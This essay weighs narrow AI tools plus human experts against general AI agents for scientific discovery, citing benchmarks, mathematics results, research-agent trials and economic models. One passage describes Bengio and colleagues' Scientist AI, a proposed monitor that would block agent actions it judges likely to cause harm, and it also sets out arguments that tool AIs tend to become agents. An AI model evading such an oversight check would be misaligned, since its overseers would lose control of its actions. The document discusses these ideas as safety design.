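The models also had to predict the effects of changing genes that were absent from the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a rule that always predicted the average response to other changes. A linear model did best when the researchers gave it data on how another type of cell responded to genetic changes. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. So the large record that a narrow system needs must also contain the right kind of example. Data on how cells normally behave may not show what happens when someone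 interferes with them.

### The dispute over scoring

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that the usual scores are at fault. In an invented example of how this could happen, ten of 1,000 genes change by 2 units and the rest don't change. A rule that predicts no change has a total squared error of 10 × 2² = 40. A model that predicts the ten changes perfectly but is off by 0.25 on each of the other 990 genes scores worse, with an error of 990 × 0.25² ≈ 62.

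The researchers tested 13 scores on 14 datasets and found that squared error was often poorly calibrated. On scores they judged better, including some that give certain genes more weight, deep-learning models beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the additive rule. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully vindicate the models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also tried other scores and sets of genes and got the same overall result. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

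Results from 2026 are still mixed. *VCBench* (2026) found that nine models had limited success with genetic changes and drugs absent from their training, while simple baselines remained competitive. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that models predicted a cell's overall state well but did much worse on how it differed from an untreated cell, especially in the largest dataset. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a test of the reverse problem, which is to identify the genetic change that caused an observed response. Three models designed to predict responses did little better than chance on this test.

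Developers are more optimistic. Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* claims that its model, TxPert, is nearly as accurate as repeating the experiment, and that it works on cell types absent from its training data. The company also concedes that widely used tests have made models in this field look better than they are.

Protein researchers had settled on a common test decades before AlphaFold, but cell biologists don't yet have one, so they can't easily tell whether a new model is an improvement. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites two comparisons, one of 27 methods on 29 datasets and the other of 13 methods on 25, which both found that different scores measure different things. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still unsettled and recommends choosing scores according to the intended use.

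The problem may still suit a narrow system. Progress at CASP was slow for two decades before AlphaFold, and someone judging protein prediction by its 2010 results would have been too pessimistic. More data on deliberate genetic changes may bring similar progress here.

### How many problems are like these?

Hassabis thinks "a lot of problems" fit his criteria, and mentions fusion, weather, materials and mathematics. We can't check this by counting announced successes, because developers publicise failures less. Suppose researchers try 100 problems and succeed on ten. If they publish all ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, a reader sees ten successes in 19 attempts, which is a success rate of 53% instead of the real 10%.

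A published success may also turn out to be weaker than it looked. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that the developers of scGPT, one of the cell models, had compared it with a linear model that seems to have predicted no change for any unfamiliar gene. Outperforming such a weak model proves little. Manyika (2026), a senior executive at Google, concedes in *Introductory Notes* that announcements of AI advances in science have included overstatement, false claims, contested results and outright failures.

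Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many problems would suit a narrow system. Judging by the evidence so far, such systems will probably solve more problems in which scientists have measured the same thing many thousands of times and agree on what counts as a good prediction. AlphaGenome's success makes this more likely, and the number of suitable problems will grow as scientists compile new datasets. Even if AI agents become good at writing specialist models, those models will still need data. The case for narrow systems is much weaker for problems like drug efficacy, where each example is expensive, slow to obtain and different from the last.

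Valuable problems often include some tasks that suit a narrow system and some that don't, as drug development does. Treating the problem AlphaFold solved and drug efficacy as separate can therefore hide how much of the value depends on solving both.

### Does AI draw science towards data-rich questions?

If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists may start to favor questions that have plenty of data. In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) describes this as a worry that researchers will concentrate on "AI-shaped" problems.

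In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI, and experts checked a sample. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. They also became research leaders 1.37 years earlier.

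To measure the breadth of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and calculated each batch's "knowledge extent":

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the batch, so the measure is the distance from c to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% lower for AI papers than for others, and AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another's work. How much researchers used AI on a topic was related to the availability of data, but hardly at all to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding.

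Hao and colleagues' comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion that AI narrows science. They compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than the whole of science with and without AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower range would reduce the breadth of science only if scientists wrote them instead of papers on other subjects. AI papers also share a vocabulary, which might make them appear more similar even when their topics differ. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, although the higher output of scientists who used AI remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers.

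*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that papers that used AI tended to be more novel as well as more cited, especially when researchers adapted AI to their field rather than just importing a tool. Both results can be true, because each paper can contain something new even if the papers as a group concentrate on fewer subjects.

AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect on biologists who use protein structures, drawing their attention towards neglected proteins. One explanation is that DeepMind needed a field with plenty of data to train AlphaFold, but the finished system supplied structures for millions of proteins that nobody had studied. A narrow system can therefore widen research within its own field, while the career rewards that Hao and colleagues found may still draw scientists away from fields with little data. Hao and colleagues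 give the origins of natural phenomena as an example of a question that scientists may neglect as they adopt AI, because the data on it are necessarily limited.

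## Which valuable tasks seem to need open-ended agency?

Narrow systems do best when scientists can put a question in a fixed form and agree on how to score the answer. Most valuable projects include some steps like this and others that are much harder to define or score. The sufficiency claim, that narrow systems used by people can deliver enough of AI's benefit, depends partly on what those other steps require. Some may need a system that plans and acts, while others may just take people a long time.

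### Three projects, step by step

An open-ended task is one whose steps, and often whose measure of success, nobody can fix in advance. A project can be open-ended even if many of its steps are not. The table breaks down a research project, such as finding a drug for an eye disease.

| Step | Fixed input and output? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | No | Its value depends on the state of the field and on what people need |
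| Read the literature | Partly | A search has a fixed form, but judging which papers matter does not |
| Form a hypothesis | Sometimes | A scientist may choose from a list of known drugs or have to think of a new mechanism |
| Design an experiment | Partly | Standard tests follow a recipe, but new ones don't |
| Run the experiment | Mostly | A protocol goes in and measurements come out |
| Interpret the results | Partly | A program can process the data but may miss a fault in the experiment |
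| Change course | No | The right response depends on what went wrong |

AlphaFold has helped with several of these steps. Its predictions gave the zebrafish researchers a hypothesis, and they help crystallographers interpret their X-ray data. In each case, a person decided to ask for a prediction and worked out what to do with it.

In a large software project, writing a function to match a specification has a fixed form, and automatic tests can score the result. Finding out what users want has no fixed form, because they often change their minds when they see a first version. Debugging is in between. A programmer guesses at the cause of a fault, changes the code, runs it and uses the result to make a better guess. Nobody can list these steps beforehand, but the tests show when the fault is fixed.

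A clinical trial takes years and may involve thousands of people, but most of it follows a protocol that the investigators write before the first patient enrols. The protocol sets out who can take part, what dose they will receive, which outcome counts and how to analyse it. A simple program can assign patients to groups at random. The open-ended work is designing the trial, persuading hospitals and patients to join, and responding to problems that the protocol does not cover.

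A long task is therefore not always an open-ended one. What matters more is how often a result calls for a different next step. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each stage has five possible results that all need different responses. A plan that covered every case in advance would have to contain this many decisions:

1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5⁹ = 2,441,406

Someone who decides as the results come in has to make only ten decisions. A trial with two stages and three possible results after the first needs a plan with just four decisions, so the investigators can write them all down.

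Even when a task requires someone to act over time, an AI agent may only make it faster. Biomni, an AI research assistant for biologists, has done two jobs that a trained biologist could have done. It analysed 458 files from wearable sensors in less than an hour. Its developers estimated that a person would need about 60 hours, according to a column by the microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra in Hindustan Times. Biomni also designed the DNA pieces and laboratory steps for a gene-cloning experiment, which scientists then completed successfully.

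Saving enough time can still change what scientists attempt. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year could do 30 of the 60-hour analyses and nothing else. If each took an hour, the same person could do 1,800, including many that would never have seemed worth 60 hours.

### From a hypothesis to a laboratory test

Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's system for generating research hypotheses, uses a large language model to run several subagents, which propose ideas, criticise them and rank those that remain. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two cases in which scientists could compare Co-Scientist's proposals with laboratory results.

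In the first, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Co-Scientist how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not published its answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations. Its top-ranked explanation matched the team's finding that some of these bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

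This is impressive, but Penadés asked the question after years of learning which details mattered, so it was probably easier to answer than the one his team had started with. His team's experiments are also the only reason we know that the first explanation was right.

The second case was a search for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, a scarring process. Gary Peltz at Stanford University picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. With so few drugs, luck is a reasonable explanation. If two of the five were going to work and the picks were random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three with this probability:

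(3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4) = 30%

The company also chose which cases to report. Results from all the laboratories that tried Co-Scientist would be more informative.

Robin, another AI system, took on more of the research cycle. According to Hindustan Times, researchers asked it how to treat the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, which can cause blindness. Robin went through 551 papers in half an hour and suggested drugs that might help eye cells clear waste. People tested several of these drugs, and two improved the cells' ability to do so. Robin then analysed the results and proposed what to do next. It therefore changed its plans in response to evidence, which Co-Scientist did not have to do in either of its cases. But people chose the disease and did the laboratory work, and nobody has shown that the drugs preserve sight.

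### Agents that search, and agents that write tools

Tasks are much easier for agents when someone can give them a score to improve. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, takes a problem written as code and a program that scores possible solutions. It uses language models to write many candidate algorithms, keeps those with the highest scores and produces variations on them, and it can repeat this without supervision. Google DeepMind credits it with helping to design the company's next AI chips, improving the analysis of genomic data and helping the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems.

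The same approach can work with physical experiments. Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, connected its robots to an AI system from OpenAI. The system suggested recipes for making a protein, the robots tried them, and the results informed the next suggestions. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction conditions, the estimated cost per gram was 40% below the study's benchmark. The system chose the experiments, but people had already set the goal of cheaper protein and the format the recipes had to follow.

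*The new AI for science is different*, an essay by a climate scientist, distinguishes AI that outputs a solution from AI that outputs a method for finding one. GraphCast returns a forecast, while AlphaEvolve returns a program that people can read, test and reuse. Google has used one such program to schedule jobs on its computers. Although it took an agent to discover, the program runs without one, and Google reportedly found it predictable and easy to debug.

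Agents also write more ordinary scientific software. Many scientists can't program well enough to build the tools they need, but they can now describe a script in plain language and get usable code in minutes. If a general agent writes a specialised program that experts then use for years, it is hard to say whether the benefit came from the agent or from a narrow system.

Agents can also call existing narrow models, including tools for protein design and weather forecasting. For example, an agent could run the search for a protein binder, discard AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions and write a laboratory protocol for the rest. AlphaFold would be unchanged, as with the simple search program.

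AlphaFold's confidence scores are an especially useful advantage over language models, which can invent facts without any sign of doubt. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that a single invented claim on page ten can invalidate an entire output. Nobody has yet developed a comparably reliable confidence score for open-ended scientific reasoning.

### Mathematics

It is harder to decide how much agency mathematics needs. A statement goes in and a proof comes out, so the task has a fixed form. If the proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. But nobody knows the route to the proof in advance, so the prover has to try ideas, notice when they fail and try others.

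AI systems have become very good at this. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a contest called First Proof. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a proof generator with a checker, solved six within the week allowed. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal model, and said finding them took about $2,000 of computation at its public prices.

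On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Most of the work came from a model it had not yet made public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover roughly 9% of those it tried.

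*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company released the prompts for only ten proofs. One of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure. That result shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

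Mathematicians began finding mistakes almost immediately. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

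A correct proof may also be of limited interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different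 proofs.

A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another famous problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* calls this claim extremely misleading. The official problem description excludes a weak form of existence unless the prover also establishes further properties, and the post argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. A proof can therefore pass every mechanical check and still prove less than its owner announced.

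The strongest result so far involved much more human direction. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that their verdict carries weight because programmers have written Lean's central checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

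Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives Alpöge's account of who did what. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude then worked out crucial parts of the argument, some of which Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison between Alpöge's months of guidance and the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results.

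These proofs show that AI can do extremely difficult work when the aim is precise, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose the aim. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the questions were so specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

### Who made the discovery?

Someone has to check whether a result was already known before it can count as an agent's discovery. In October 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI researchers announced that it had solved them, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't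 know of a solution.

The Navier–Stokes result led to a more serious dispute. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had also been working on the problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the allegation were true, the result would be weaker evidence of what an agent can find by itself. To judge a model's contribution, we need a record of what people gave it and what it added.

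### Two research questions without an agreed score

In most research, an agent has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble the examples that a model for tables of data was built to handle.

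For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Their own papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues fixed one software bug that the agents could not get past, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Most collaborators surveyed beforehand had been too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

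The resulting papers were poor, and reviewers scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers', but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

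The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review program did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research. This suggests that AI can recognise bad research better than it can produce good research. But both papers deserved rejection, so the AI reviewer might reject everything.

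Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways, so the weakness was not limited to one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems a few months after research agents failed at two questions about AI. OpenAI's mathematical model was newer, which may explain part of the difference. But a prover can also tell when a step fails, and a complete proof settles the question. The research agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth another day's work, and they judged badly.

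### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Agents and narrow systems both depend on validation, which means testing a prediction or proposal against the world. If a laboratory can test T hypotheses a year and has H to choose from, then:

discoveries per year = min(H, T) × p

Here p is the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be right. For example, if a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, can test 50 a year and finds that 10% of those are right, it makes five discoveries a year. If an agent supplies 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory still makes five. If the agent helps it choose better hypotheses to test, so that 20% are right, it makes ten. An agent that adds many plausible but wrong hypotheses could lower p and reduce the number of discoveries.

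The liver fibrosis result would therefore matter if it holds up across more drugs, because it would show that Co-Scientist improved the choice of what to test. GNoME has the same problem as an agent that produces more ideas than people can test, since it has proposed far more crystals than chemists can make. Weather models largely avoid this problem because forecasters can check every forecast against the weather that follows, without running experiments.

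Laboratories can expand, though slowly. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. But automated laboratories suit only some fields, and robots can't make cells grow faster. Researchers are now testing whether removing a protein called amyloid before symptoms appear can delay Alzheimer's disease, and generating more hypotheses won't produce that answer sooner.

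In mathematics, Lean has removed much of this delay, but understanding proofs still takes people a long time. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes the same situation for the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in computer science. OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate, but when he wrote, people had only just begun trying to understand it.

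AI can also speed up refutation. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a human proof by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

### A ranking of tasks by the agency they need

The list is ordered from tasks that need no agency to those that seem to need the most. This order is a judgement, and is least certain in the middle.

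1. Making a prediction in a fixed form, such as a protein structure or a weather forecast. AlphaFold and GraphCast do this without responding to anything that happens after they receive their input.

2. Analysing data by a standard method. Biomni saves people the work of choosing and writing the software, but a fixed program can do the analysis once someone has written it.

3. Proposing hypotheses for a question that an expert has framed. Co-Scientist needed wide knowledge and a way to compare ideas, but it returned its answers without running an experiment.

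4. Improving something against a fixed score. The next attempt depends on earlier results, so this requires some agency, though a simple search program can supply it. AlphaEvolve's advantage is that it can propose new algorithms as well as adjust old ones.

5. Proving a given theorem. The prover must change its approach many times, but it acts only on symbols and can check its work. A specialised prover might be enough, so the case for a general agent is uncertain.

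6. Debugging a large program, or running a series of experiments in which each result shapes the next. Robin did part of this with human hands in the laboratory, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering almost unaided.

7. Running a clinical trial. The protocol settles most decisions, but someone has to deal with patients, hospitals and unexpected events for years. This placing rests on how trials work, since the agents discussed here have not run one.

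8. Pursuing an open research question, including choosing it and recognising when to start again. The two rejected papers suggest that technical skill is not enough for this. They don't show that the judgement has to come from an AI agent, since the original authors had answered both questions themselves.

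## Could narrow tools and human experts replace general AI agents?

People could keep doing the parts of research that require judgement and use narrow systems to make predictions. The sufficiency claim is that this would provide enough of AI's benefits that people could delay or forgo general agents. Several researchers have proposed something similar, although most would keep AI systems far more general than AlphaFold.

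### Proposals for AI without general agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to work out safe goals for a superintelligent AI. He thought it had overlooked a safer option, which he called tool AI. In his account, a tool and an agent both use the data they have to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, so that a person can decide what to do. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to choose another.

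Karnofsky's idea of a tool covers much more than AlphaFold. A tool in his sense could be as intelligent as any agent, and could plan an entire research programme as long as it didn't carry out the plan. He would let it collect data through a few simple actions that people had approved in advance, and give it more freedom as experiments showed which of its requests no longer needed review. He pointed out that almost all software already worked as a tool. That was a reasonable point in 2012, but leading AI companies have since turned to building agents.

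In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University, proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some would help develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted without any single system pursuing long-term goals. Drexler writes in a post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that he takes the importance of concerns about dangerous agents for granted, and he doesn't claim that his proposal removes the danger.

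The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark want people to build tools instead of AGI. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, so he would allow systems that have only one or two of these. According to *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, Tegmark has emphasised that controllable tools could bring major advances in health care, climate and development.

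*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would have broad knowledge but no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio led the later work on disinterested predictors, which develops the same idea.

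Scientist AI could help design experiments without being an agent. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Both predict that experiment 1 has a 50% chance of a positive result, so running it wouldn't help show which theory is right. For experiment 2, theory A predicts a 90% chance and theory B a 10% chance. A positive result would raise the probability of theory A from 50% to 90%. A researcher could use these predictions to choose experiment 2.

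Bengio and his co-authors propose Scientist AI as an alternative to today's agents, but they would also use it to supervise agents that people build anyway. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. They hope it could later help people build superintelligent systems more safely.

| Proposal | Breadth of knowledge | What could act on its own | AlphaFold's role as evidence |
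|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | Could be general | At first, only simple data collection | None, since he wrote eight years before AlphaFold 2 |
| AI services (Drexler) | Each service bounded, the collection general | Services within their own tasks | Little, since he wrote before AlphaFold 2 |
| Tools instead of AGI (Aguirre and Tegmark) | Narrow or general | Systems that don't combine autonomy with both generality and high intelligence | An example of what they would keep |
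| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | General | Agents whose actions pass its checks | Not essential, since the case rests on its design |

Karl von Wendt, who wants specialised systems instead of AGI, relies on AlphaFold more heavily than any of these researchers. AlphaFold's success is good evidence for his kind of proposal, at least in fields with enough data. It provides much less evidence about a system that answers questions on every subject or plans a research programme.

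### Doing a biologist's whole job

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that the largest gains will come from AI that does everything a biologist does. He calls AlphaFold a revolutionary breakthrough, but thinks people underestimate AI when they picture it only as a way of analysing data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, tells people or robots how to run them and invents new methods. Millions of copies could work at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in such systems.

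Dario Amodei argues that a few discoveries, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR gene editing, are behind much of biology's progress. He estimates that biologists make about one discovery this important each year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks the rate could rise at least tenfold with many more talented researchers. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

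Amodei acknowledges that progress is limited because cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, data are often poor, and clinical trials take years. Asimov Press also identifies the speed of experiments and the complexity of biology as the main bottlenecks. Laboratories could still make ten times as many discoveries a year by running ten times as many projects at once, even if each took as long as before. But this wouldn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, which Amodei says is common.

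Many of the discoveries on Amodei's list are also tools. CRISPR has no goals, and its benefits come from people using it to answer their own questions. Biologists can likewise apply AlphaFold, a single technique, to millions of proteins. His examples therefore support the view that better tools drive biology forward, but they don't establish that AI agents have to invent those tools.

The best argument for agents here is that few teams have the skill to build a system like AlphaFold. An agent that could do such a team's work might build specialised systems for hundreds of neglected problems, as long as the data existed. Agents haven't yet shown this ability in open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues commissioned two papers from them, and both deserved rejection.

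### The bottleneck calculation

A tool can't speed up a project by more than the time its step takes. If a step takes a share p of a project's time and a tool makes that step s times faster, then:

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose predicting a structure takes 20% of a project's time and a tool makes it instant. The project then runs 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. A ten-year project now takes eight years, and no further improvement to the tool can shorten it. To make the project ten times as fast, people would have to eliminate 90% of its original duration.

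We can use the same calculation to compare tools with agents. Here is an invented ten-year project:

| Work | Original time | With a perfect tool | With perfect agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting and designing molecules | 2 years | 0 | 0 |
| Planning, interpreting and coordinating | 3 years | 3 years | 0 |
| Waiting for cells, animals and patients | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| **Total** | **10 years** | **8 years** | **5 years** |

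The agents double the project's speed, while the tool increases it by 25%. If waiting took eight of the ten years and the tool's step took the other two, agents would save no time beyond what the tool already saves. Agents should therefore have the greatest advantage in work that is mostly thinking and coordination, such as software development, and a smaller one in medicine.

This calculation measures only the time one project takes. A tool can also prevent failures, or suggest an idea as AlphaFold did in the zebrafish research, so a small speed-up doesn't necessarily mean a small benefit.

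Human work can also become a bottleneck as AI gets cheaper. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI task will fall at least fourfold each year if recent trends continue. They note that any tasks still requiring people would then hold back the economy, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

For example, suppose an analysis costs a company $500 in computing and $500 in expert review. If the computing cost falls fourfold each year, it will be about $8 after three years, while the review will still cost $500. Cheap tools may therefore make agents more attractive, because review would then be 98% of the total and the company would have much more to gain from an agent that makes the review unnecessary than from even cheaper computing.

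### Would agents outcompete tools?

The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents because they want results rather than advice, and because waiting for human approval slows a system down. He also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. In chess contests that allowed players to use programs, people at first helped by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies build agents because customers want them, and that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more like agents. Replying to an earlier version of this argument, Karnofsky said that anyone who releases an unsafe agent to gain power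 is ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy is security measures that prevent the release. Gwern gives good reasons to expect agents to take market share from tools, but his argument is mainly about what people will choose, and they may choose agents even if tools could have provided enough of the benefit.

### Research and ordinary work

Even if tools were enough for science, they might miss most of AI's economic value. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to growth in US labour productivity, the value of what workers produce per hour. Productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public R&D contributed about as much:

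(0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21%

About half the growth came from giving workers more machinery, buildings and other capital. Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge accounted for much of the rest. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will add more value by doing ordinary jobs than by speeding up research.

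Automating ordinary jobs would usually require systems that can use software, work with people and finish long projects. Erdil and Barnett think automating research would require these abilities too. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone. They expect AI to have taken over many jobs that are more routine by the time it can do a researcher's whole job.

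The 21% figure probably understates the importance of research, because the accounting separates R&D from capital. When a hospital buys its first MRI scanner, the purchase counts as capital, although the scanner exists only because of earlier research. Erdil and Barnett accept that new technology is essential in the long run, and they consider the objection that the data undervalue R&D. They calculate that even if R&D caused all the growth that capital and labour don't explain, a 1% increase in R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour.

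Labour productivity also leaves out much of what people want from science. A drug that gives retired people five more healthy years may barely affect output per hour, but most people would consider it an enormous benefit. Erdil and Barnett have a strong case that research tools would provide only a minority of AI's economic value, but their case is weaker against someone who mainly wants cures and would gladly do without automated office work.

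### An economic model of tools and agents

Sytsma estimates how much economic growth people would give up by using only tools. He simulates an economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions, called Tool World and Agent World. In simplified notation, the two versions produce:

Tool World output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World output = K^0.35 × (A × (L + wN))^0.65

Here K is capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and w is the number of people whose work one agent can do. If agents did as much work as the entire human workforce, the labour term would double and output would rise by about 57%, even with the same capital and technology.

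In Tool World, AI contributes only by helping human researchers improve technology. In Agent World, AI systems also work as researchers themselves, and their number can grow much faster than the human population. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions and obtained these results:

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
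| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

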